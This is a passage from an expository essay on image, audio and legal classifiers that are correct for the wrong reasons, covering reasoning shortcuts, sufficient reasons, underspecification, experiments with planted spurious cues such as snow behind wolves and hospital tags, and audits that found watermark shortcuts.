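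Someone who thinks that classifiers have only causes, not reasons, can accept most of this and still distinguish classifiers from people. A person who says "there was snow, so it must be a wolf" can withdraw the conclusion on hearing that huskies also live in snow, but an image classifier cannot consider an objection. Its output depends on the snow, and an observer interprets that dependence as a bad premise. On this view, "wrong reason" is a criticism of the developers, or of anyone who trusts the system, and applies to the network only figuratively.

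The dispute makes little difference to how decisions are sorted, as long as "the model's reason" means the evidence its output depended on. Both sides agree that the output depended on the snow, and both can ask whether snow is good evidence for a wolf. Zerilli's test of a good explanation is a bigger problem, because an explanation can predict outputs without identifying what produced them. He discusses a hypothetical program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, in a population where both correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, even though race was not an input. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to a real social pattern. But it is wrong about which evidence the program used, since changing age, criminal history and race one at a time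 would show that only the first two affect the score.

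## Proofs that correct labels do not settle the reasons

Correct labels do not show which evidence a classifier used, and in small cases we can prove this by counting the rules that fit the labels. Suppose that every training photograph either contains both an oven and the estate agent's logo, with the label "kitchen", or contains neither, with some other label. The labels do not determine how to classify a photograph with an oven and no logo, or a logo and no oven. Four rules fit the data perfectly: "kitchen if oven", "kitchen if logo", "kitchen if both" and "kitchen if either". More photographs of these two kinds would not rule out any of them.

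One remedy is to build more knowledge of the task into the classifier. Researchers in *neuro-symbolic AI*, which joins neural networks to logical rules, do this with two-stage classifiers. A neural network, here called the recogniser, turns the input into concepts, and a fixed rule then computes the label from them. Because the developers write the rule themselves, training cannot replace it with a spurious one. But they usually have no record of which concepts each training example contains, because making one is expensive, so the recogniser has to learn its concepts from the labels alone.

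### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A recogniser that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians still produces the correct decision every time. No number of photographs labelled with the correct decision would expose the mistake, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. The mistake matters when someone reuses the recogniser with a different rule. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, so an ambulance with this recogniser would drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

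They call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input, α(*g*) the concepts that the recogniser reports for it, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn it and

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in training, but α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one possible *g*.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) express the same idea in probabilities in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*. They say a model takes a shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model of its kind could, but its probabilities for the concepts differ from the true ones.

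The car that stops for a pedestrian after reporting a red light is right for a wrong reason, but it doesn't rely on a spurious cue. Its output depended on the pedestrian, whose presence is good evidence for stopping, and a faithful saliency map would highlight the pedestrian. The recogniser's mistake was to classify the pedestrian as a red light, and a saliency map doesn't show which concept the recogniser assigned to the highlighted area.

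### Three readings of five digits

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) contains an example small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a pair of handwritten digits between 0 and 4, the label is their sum, and the rule is ordinary addition. One recogniser reads both digits. The training set has 2,940 examples, but they show only four different sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

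Let *r*(2) be the digit the recogniser reports when the input shows a 2, and likewise for the other digits. The recogniser must satisfy four equations to label every training example correctly.

1. *r*(0) + *r*(0) = 0, so *r*(0) = 0.
2. *r*(0) + *r*(1) = 1, so *r*(1) = 1.
3. *r*(2) + *r*(3) = 5, so *r*(3) = 5 − *r*(2).
4. *r*(2) + *r*(4) = 6, so *r*(4) = 6 − *r*(2).

The recogniser can only report digits from 0 to 4. Since *r*(4) is at most 4, *r*(2) must be at least 2, so it can be 2, 3 or 4. Each of these values determines the rest.

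| | Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer to 2 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Other shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign a reported digit to each of the five real ones. Only three of these assignments fit the four training sums, and the labels are the same under all three. Testing the recogniser on a new sum, 2 + 2, would show which one it learned, because the result would be 4, 6 or 8. Ignoring the order of the digits, training left out eleven pairs, and ten of them would expose both shortcuts. The exception is 1 + 1, because all three assignments give the same digit for 1. If the developers added 2 + 2 = 4 to the training set, *r*(2) would have to be 2, and the equations would then give *r*(3) = 3 and *r*(4) = 4.

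The number of readings that fit also depends on which digits the recogniser may report. If it could report any digit from 0 to 9, six readings would fit the same four sums.

Renaming the concepts afterwards would correct some shortcuts but not others. It would work for the car, where the recogniser distinguishes pedestrians from red lights but swaps their names. It would not work for the digits, because the recogniser's reports lose a distinction that addition requires. One shortcut reports both 2 and 4 as 3, and the other reports both 1 and 3 as 1. Even with the same recogniser, the category of a decision depends on the input. A model with such a shortcut is right for a right reason on 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, because it reads those digits correctly. It is right for a wrong reason on 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and on 2 + 2 it makes an error caused by missing knowledge.

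### When only the correct reading is left

With more varied sums, the labels can be enough to rule out shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) considers addition with the digits 0 to 9 and all 100 pairs in the training data. If the recogniser reads each digit separately, no shortcut remains, because the sum of a digit with itself fixes that digit's value. For example, if 7 + 7 must come to 14, then *r*(7) must be 7.

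This proof fails if the recogniser processes both digits together, because it could then output a different pair with the same sum. Ten pairs add up to 9, and the recogniser could map each of them to any of the ten, which allows 10¹⁰ mappings for that sum alone.

A classifier can misread its inputs and still label them all correctly, even when it trains on every possible input and reads each part separately. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which each input shows two binary digits and the label indicates whether they differ. A recogniser that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 labels all four possible inputs correctly, because flipping both digits never changes whether they differ, so no further input could expose the error. If the recogniser reads the two digits together, 16 mappings fit all four inputs, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

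A theorem that Marconato and colleagues restate gives general conditions under which the correct concepts are the only solution:

- the true concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the label, and the classifier has the correct rule;
- each input has one definite set of concepts, and each set of concepts has one definite label;
- if the model divides its probability between two sets of concepts with different labels, it becomes less certain of the label than it would be with the better of the two;
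- a count of the wrong mappings that fit every training label, including only those that report one definite set of concepts for each true set, comes to zero.

Given unlimited data, any model that then fits the labels as well as possible has the right concepts. The third condition rules out shortcuts in which the recogniser splits its probability between several readings, so only the definite ones need counting. For the five digits the count is two. Developers can sometimes do this count by computer before training, which makes the theorem useful in small tasks. It applies less well to photographs of real rooms, because a half-hidden appliance might be an oven or a dishwasher, and no known rule can always tell from a list of objects whether a room is a kitchen.

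Even if a shortcut exists, training may not find it. The theory generally assumes that the recogniser can learn any mapping from inputs to concepts, but a real network learns some mappings more readily than others. Whether it learns a wrong one has to be tested, and experiments have found many cases where it does. For example, Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested a standard neuro-symbolic model on an addition task in which each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd digits. The model scored 4 per cent at recognising the digits before they gave it a labelled example of each digit as a reference point.

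Such a model's confidence doesn't show that its concepts are right either. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* that models with shortcuts report wrong concepts confidently even when most of their labels are correct. A developer who needs only the labels, and only on data like the training data, can ignore this. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm in that case, as would a reliabilist.

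### Decisions with more than one sufficient reason

Even when the concepts are correct and the rule is fully known, a decision may have more than one reason. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a *sufficient reason* as a minimal set of facts about an input that guarantees the decision. Every input that shares those facts gets the same decision, but this is no longer guaranteed if any fact is removed from the set.

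A classifier might use the rule "kitchen if there is an oven, or if there is a counter and white light". The white light is a spurious cue, which might get into the rule because the agent used a flash in kitchens. A photograph with an oven, a counter and white light has two sufficient reasons for the label "kitchen". One is the oven, since any picture with an oven gets that label. The other is the counter and white light together, which produce the label even without an oven, though neither does so alone. The oven and the counter together also guarantee the label, but they are not a minimal set, because the counter is unnecessary.

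This decision is therefore correct for a right reason and also for a partly wrong one, and the rule does not rank one above the other. The usual way to find a reason is to remove something and see whether the output changes. Here, removing only the oven, only the counter or only the white light leaves the label the same, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered. The label changes only when the oven and at least one of the other two are removed together.

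Darwiche and Hirth's test for forbidden features, which they call protected features, handles this case. They were concerned with facts such as an applicant's sex, but the test applies equally to a spurious cue. They call a decision biased if changing only forbidden features could alter the decision. This is the causal standard for a spurious cue, applied to one input. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a forbidden feature.

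If some sufficient reason contains no forbidden feature, changing the forbidden features leaves that reason in place, so the decision stays the same. If every sufficient reason contains a forbidden feature, the values of the permitted features cannot be enough to fix the decision. If they were, some smallest set of them would be a sufficient reason with no forbidden feature. Some change to the forbidden features must therefore alter the decision.

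A second theorem concerns the whole classifier, which counts as biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions, biased or not, has a sufficient reason that contains a forbidden feature. The kitchen rule shows how the two theorems apply together when white light is the forbidden feature.

| Photograph | Label | Sufficient reasons | Does this decision depend on the light? |
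|---|---|---|---|
| Oven, counter, white light | Kitchen | Oven; or counter and white light | No |
| Oven, counter, yellow light | Kitchen | Oven | No |
| No oven, counter, white light | Kitchen | Counter and white light | Yes |
| No oven, counter, yellow light | Not kitchen | No oven and no white light | Yes |
| No oven, no counter, white light | Not kitchen | No oven and no counter | No |

The decision in the top row passes the test, but its second sufficient reason proves that the classifier's label for some other photograph depends on the light. The third and fourth rows are an example, since they differ only in the light but get different labels. An auditor can therefore find a fault in a classifier from a decision that the fault did not affect.

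Forbidden features can influence a decision even when changing any one of them alone would not alter it. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob failed the exam but has good grades, is male and comes from a rich hometown. He would still be admitted if only his sex or only his hometown were different, but not if both were. Each of his two sufficient reasons contains a forbidden feature, so the test correctly finds the decision biased.

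Darwiche and Hirth assess the decision separately from the classifier, which is probably the best way to treat overdetermined cases. The kitchen decision is acceptable because it would stay the same without the spurious cue, but the classifier still needs repair.

Sufficient reasons do not show what a classifier "used" in every sense of the word. One program might check for an oven first and stop when it finds one. Another might check for the counter and the light first, and look for an oven only if that fails. Both programs make the same decision on every input, and sufficient reasons depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions, so their sufficient reasons are identical. But on the photograph with all three features, the second program never looks for the oven.

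The theory also needs a classifier whose inputs are separate facts, such as "oven" and "white light", and whose decisions can be written as a logical formula. Darwiche and Hirth build on methods that convert certain classifiers, including some types of neural network, into logical circuits. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out, so listing them all is often impractical. Given a suitable circuit, Darwiche and Hirth can compute, in time proportional to the circuit's size, a single formula that contains them all.

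In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) extended this to decision trees with several classes and numeric inputs, but found that computing even one shortest sufficient reason is hard for a broad range of classifiers. People use approximations for classifiers these methods can't handle. Darwiche and Hirth regard LIME as an approximation, and note that such methods can leave out facts a sufficient reason needs or include facts it doesn't.

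### Reasons inside a network

Sufficient reasons treat a classifier as a table of inputs and outputs. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, look for reasons in a network's individual neurons, the small units whose activations it computes on the way to an output. They take a sample of inputs with their labels and record a neuron's activation on each one. This list of numbers is the neuron's *reasons vector*. To find how strongly the neuron supports a proposition *A*, such as "the image shows a 3", they start with a probability for each input in the sample, multiply it by *e* raised to the neuron's activation on that input, and rescale so that the total is 1. The strength of the reason is

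½ log (odds of *A* afterwards / odds of *A* before).

Suppose the sample has four equally likely images, two of them 3s, and the neuron's activation is 1 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to *e*, so the strength is ½. A negative strength means the activation counts against the proposition. For a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add the vectors.

They tested the definition on a small network that classified handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it, then drove those neurons' activations in the opposite direction on images of that digit. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. Disturbing 20 neurons so strongly might change many answers anyway, so their reverse test is more informative. They took images of other digits, altered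 the neurons that most strongly supported a chosen digit, and checked whether the network now reported that digit. For seven of the ten digits, it did so about 60 per cent of the time.

These results suggest that the strengths partly reflect how the network reaches its output, but the strengths do not show whether a reason is right. If the sample came from the estate agent's listings, a neuron that responded to the logo could support "kitchen" as strongly as one that responded to ovens.

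### Equally accurate models in practice

The proofs show that several solutions can fit the same labels. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) investigated empirically whether ordinary training produces different solutions. They call a task *underspecified* when training can return many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data but differ in other ways. The four rules for ovens and logos are a small example of this.

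D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same method, changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values. They did this with systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, all good enough for commercial use. The resulting models did about equally well on ordinary test data. But on *stress tests*, sets of inputs that check for a particular weakness likely to matter in use, some did much better than others, depending on the arbitrary choices made in training. If the stress tests had simply been harder, all the models should have got worse by about the same amount.

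This is good evidence that real systems have the freedom described in the proofs. It also means that an audit of one trained model may not apply to the next, even if the developers change only the seed. But a difference in stress-test scores does not show what evidence each model relied on. A model that does badly on photographs from a new hospital may depend on a metal token, the make of the scanner or something nobody has thought of. To tell these apart, a researcher has to control the cue and observe how the output changes with it.

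## Experiments in which the wrong reason is planted

A researcher controls a cue most completely by planting it. Ross and colleagues did so when they joined flower measurements to tumour data, and later experiments follow much the same plan:

1. Choose a cue that has nothing to do with the task, such as a mark in the corner of a picture, and add it to the training examples of one class.
2. Train a classifier on these examples.
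3. Confirm that the classifier uses the cue, for instance by adding it to pictures of other classes and counting how many labels change.
4. Find out whether an explanation method, or a person who uses one, can identify the cue.

Step 3 gives researchers a known answer to check explanations against, which they rarely have for an ordinary classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same cue as the training data, so accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier relies on that cue. Other researchers plant cues to compare training methods, or remove objects from training pictures to create gaps in the classifier's knowledge.

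### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

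They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

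These are large changes, though Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the effect. The conditions were also favourable, since both errors pointed to the snow and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation.

Another experiment in the same paper used a simulated user. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews, each twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then looked for pairs of classifiers with almost the same validation accuracy but clearly different test accuracy. The simulated user picked the better classifier more reliably with LIME's explanations than with those of a simpler method. But it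 treated every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation as untrustworthy, so Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a user would recognise a bad cue.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that assumption. They imagined an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They used hand X-rays for judging bone maturity, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. They planted three cues, each paired with a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag was paired with the class for children who had not reached puberty.

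To confirm that a classifier *f* relied on a cue that went with class *c*, they took examples *x* that did not contain the cue and that the classifier did not put in class *c*. They then added the cue and calculated a *spurious score*:

P(*f*(*x* with the cue) = *c* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *c*).

A classifier counted as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

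Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods. Three use gradients: the plain input gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture; and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The fourth, guided backpropagation, works backwards through the network and discards negative values. They compared the maps using a standard score for how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores for the tag across the three sets of pictures.

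| Measure | Maps compared | Desirable score | Gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known cue | Reliant classifier on a tagged picture; ideal map of the tag alone | High | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal classifiers, both on an untagged picture | Low | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal classifiers, both on a tagged picture | Low | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
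| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal classifier on a tagged picture; ideal map of the tag alone | Low | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The top row is fairly encouraging, because someone who suspects the tag and has a tagged picture will usually see it in the map. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient's map resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A user who looked for the tag could easily reject a sound classifier.

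Guided backpropagation found the tag best and also gave the strongest false alarms. *Sanity checks* of saliency maps suggest a possible explanation. In these checks, researchers replace the numbers a network has learned with random ones and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't show what the network learned. According to Adebayo and colleagues, earlier studies had found that methods of this type give maps that don't depend on what is in the network's higher layers. Such a map may highlight a tag because it is a conspicuous object, whether or not the classifier uses it.

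The cause-for-concern measure simulates an engineer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn her. Their results support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because scores of 0.32 to 0.42 mean a weak resemblance on their own scale, so the gradient maps of the two classifiers did differ. The difference would probably not help the engineer, who has no normal classifier to compare hers with. The score is also hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal classifiers, whose maps might differ by as much. For the blurred background, none of the four methods worked reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for.

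They also tested two other types of explanation. With TCAV, a user collects pictures that show a concept, and the method measures how sensitive the classifier's score for a class is to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only the finger joints and wrist bones that a radiologist would inspect, they could not detect a difference between reliant and normal classifiers. The other method ranks the training pictures by their influence on an output. To find the tag this way, a user has to choose a tagged picture and then notice that the most influential training pictures also have tags.

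Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Reliant classifier, no warning | Reliant classifier, warning |
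|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is fair if "effective" means that people reject a bad classifier. But unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the reliant one a 3, while those who saw no explanation showed no such difference. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate without giving them enough grounds to reject the classifier.

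### Information that people cannot read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to these measures and reached a more favourable answer. They applied the measures to maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any classifier. The noise scored 0.965 for detection of a known cue, while a perfect map scored 1. A measure that can give noise a nearly perfect score is a poor guide to whether a method works. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no resemblance between two random images, so the scores probably depend a good deal on how the maps are made and scaled.

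Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second classifier, a detector that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a planted cue. They used computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, in which the cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal ones. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each type. The detector's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

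The detector was right more than 50 per cent of the time with every method. On flat shapes, it was right for 72 to 83 per cent of saliency maps and 80 to 89 per cent of lists of influential training examples. On three-dimensional scenes, it was right for at least 98 per cent of saliency maps. It did almost as well with maps of cue-free pictures from other classes, where a person could see no sign of a fault. It did worst with extracted concepts, with scores as low as 57 per cent.

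The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice a fault, and Cardozo and colleagues asked whether an explanation contains any trace of one. Both answers can be correct if explanations contain a trace that people can't see, which is how Cardozo and colleagues interpret their results, though they did not test human users.

The later study also uses "unknown" in a weaker sense. Nobody described the cue to the detector, but it was trained on explanations of 140 models, labelled by whether each model relied on that same cue. An engineer with one suspect classifier has no such labelled explanations. A better test for her purposes would train the detector on squares and stripes and then try it on a cue that was not in its training data. The detector might also be right for a wrong reason, because the reliant and normal models were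 trained on different data, and this difference may have left traces in the explanations besides dependence on the cue. The detector's success on pictures unconnected with the cue is impressive, but such a side effect would also be hardest to rule out on those pictures.

### Putting the cue into words

A newer approach is to name the cue, so that the user doesn't have to spot it in a map. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tried this with sound classifiers. They planted laughter as a cue for applause by choosing applause clips that also contained laughter, and clips without laughter for the other four classes, adding nothing to the recordings. They also built a clean version of the training data, using applause clips without laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds.

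The method silences short stretches of a clip to find which ones affect the output, and keeps only the most important tenth. Six models that generate text from audio then describe what is left. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into five concepts for each class, and a concept is kept if at least three of the six models support it. The table shows how well the classifiers trained on the planted data did on test clips with and without the cue. The score is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly left out.

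| Class and planted cue | Score with the cue | Score without it | Concepts that the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

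Four classifiers did significantly worse without the cue, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these four classifiers had learned it. The method clearly identified three of the four cues. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", which might not lead an auditor to listen to the clips. One of the six models identified the wind, but the method discarded its answer because three models had to agree. The method did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one, or any of the planted cues for the classifiers trained on clean data.

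This is a better result for unsuspected cues than Adebayo and colleagues obtained, because "laughter" appears in the list whether or not anyone suspected it. The comparison is loose, because the sounds, the classifiers and the test of success were different. Bolaños and colleagues checked the lists against cues they had planted themselves, and no outside users tried to spot the fault. The lists also contained mistakes. The "sneezing" was a small dog's high-pitched voice. For the clean applause classifier, the method reported an "explosion" that was really dense clapping and a "beep" that may have been music cut off abruptly.

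The same classifier's list included "crowd noise", and 21 of its 30 applause clips had labels for crowd sounds. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a shortcut they found but had not planted. It may be one, but they did not compare the classifier's scores with and without crowd noise, although they had done so for the planted cues. Crowd noise might also be reasonable evidence of applause.

### Testing one legal condition at a time

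Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, did without explanation methods altogether. They planted the right reasons instead of a wrong one. They wrote down a rule, generated cases from it, and tested whether a classifier had learned each part. Their main example, from a 1993 study by Bench-Capon, is a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

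- be of pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the United Kingdom;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Steging and colleagues trained small neural networks on 2,400 fictional applicants, half of them eligible, and included 52 irrelevant details about each one. The networks classified about 99 per cent of new applicants correctly. The researchers then made a test set in which every applicant met all the conditions except, in some cases, the one about pension age. The networks scored between 50 and 53 per cent on this set. On a similar set for the distance condition, they scored 50 per cent, which is what a network would score by accepting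 everyone. With 50,000 training applicants, overall accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent, but the networks still scored only 60 to 67 per cent on these two sets.

The networks could achieve high overall accuracy because the average ineligible applicant failed about four conditions. A network that ignores age will still correctly refuse a 40-year-old who has £8,000 in capital and is not married to the patient. It wrongly accepts a 40-year-old who meets every other condition, but such applicants were rare in the ordinary data. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of cases correctly.

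Steging and colleagues then redesigned the training data so that each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. They report in a short summary of the work that average accuracy on the pension-age set rose from 63.24 to 97.66 per cent, while accuracy on the regular test fell only from 99.79 to 99.29. The networks had always been able to learn the age condition, but they could classify the original data accurately without learning it well.

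Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. The rules have five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 cases. Networks trained on about 35 per cent of these cases scored 98 to 99 per cent on the general test. One condition is that the act must be attributable to the person who did it. On the test set for that condition, the networks scored 91 to 94 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for always answering "yes". They say that the largest network wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the act was not attributable. The accuracy figures imply a lower error rate in those cases, roughly half to three-quarters, but on either figure the networks had learned the condition badly.

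This method tests reasons through behaviour alone. If only one condition varies in a test set and the outputs follow it, the outputs must depend on that condition in those cases. The method does not rely on saliency maps, and Steging and colleagues point out that explanation methods do not always detect faults like these. They describe the networks as making right decisions for wrong reasons. "Missing knowledge" is probably a better description, because excess capital is a good reason to refuse an applicant, and the networks' fault was that they had not learned about age.

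The approach needs someone who knows the rule, so it would not work for recognising kitchens, where nobody can state one. Test sets for known conditions also can't identify a cue that nobody thought of. If one of the 52 irrelevant details had correlated with eligibility in the training data, the networks might have scored badly on every special test set, and the scores would not have shown which detail was the cause.

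### Planted cues and ordinary ones

People who plant a cue know what it is and usually make it strong. In the planted version of the sound data, every applause clip contained laughter, and no clip in the other classes did. An ordinary cue may appear in only some examples of a class, overlap with other cues, or have no obvious name, so a method that finds a planted cue may still miss an ordinary one. But a method that misses a strong planted cue is unlikely to find a weaker one, so failures in these experiments are probably more informative than successes.

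Researchers can reduce the problem by varying the cue's strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a small patch correlated with the label "dog" and varies how common the patch is across four versions of the training photographs. It tests whether the classifier labels pictures of ships "dog" when they have the patch, and whether the attribution method highlights the patch. Varying the strength makes the planted cue more like a natural one, although the experimenters still know where it is.

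These experiments also use cues that hardly anyone would defend, such as a hospital tag. A method's success with such cues does not show how people would judge less clear-cut ones, such as water behind a ship or crowd noise behind applause, once the method had pointed them out.

A classifier doesn't always use an association in the data, even a strong one, as the dog and the clock showed. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found the same with cues that nobody had planted. In their task, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They identified ten patterns in ordinary training data that were associated with particular labels, and edited each one out of sample sentences while trying to keep the relation between the sentences the same. A classifier built on the language model BERT changed its outputs in the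 expected direction for nine of the patterns, and one built on a related model, RoBERTa, did so for six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present.

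## Audits of classifiers trained on ordinary data

When a classifier is trained on ordinary data, an auditor does not know in advance which cue to look for or whether the classifier uses it, as they would if the cue had been planted. Auditors have tried to find out by examining attributions, by writing test cases in which a suspected cue points to the wrong answer, and by running the classifier on data from another source.

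### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues audited two classifiers that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics on small patches of a picture and combines them in a weighted sum. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

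They computed attributions with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through a classifier. It divides the output score among the units that fed the output, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels. If *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *R*ⱼ is unit *j*'s share, then unit *i* receives

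*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *k* runs over all the units that fed unit *j*. For example, if a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output, so the map accounts for the whole score, which an input gradient does not.

On one horse photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such watermarks, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing them.

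Reading maps one by one is too slow for a large collection, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search:

1. Compute a map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering program.
4. Use the program's output to judge how many groups are clearly separate, and have a person look at examples from each.

For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The tag appeared in two groups because the program groups maps only by where the highlights fall. Two different cues in the same corner could presumably end up in one group.

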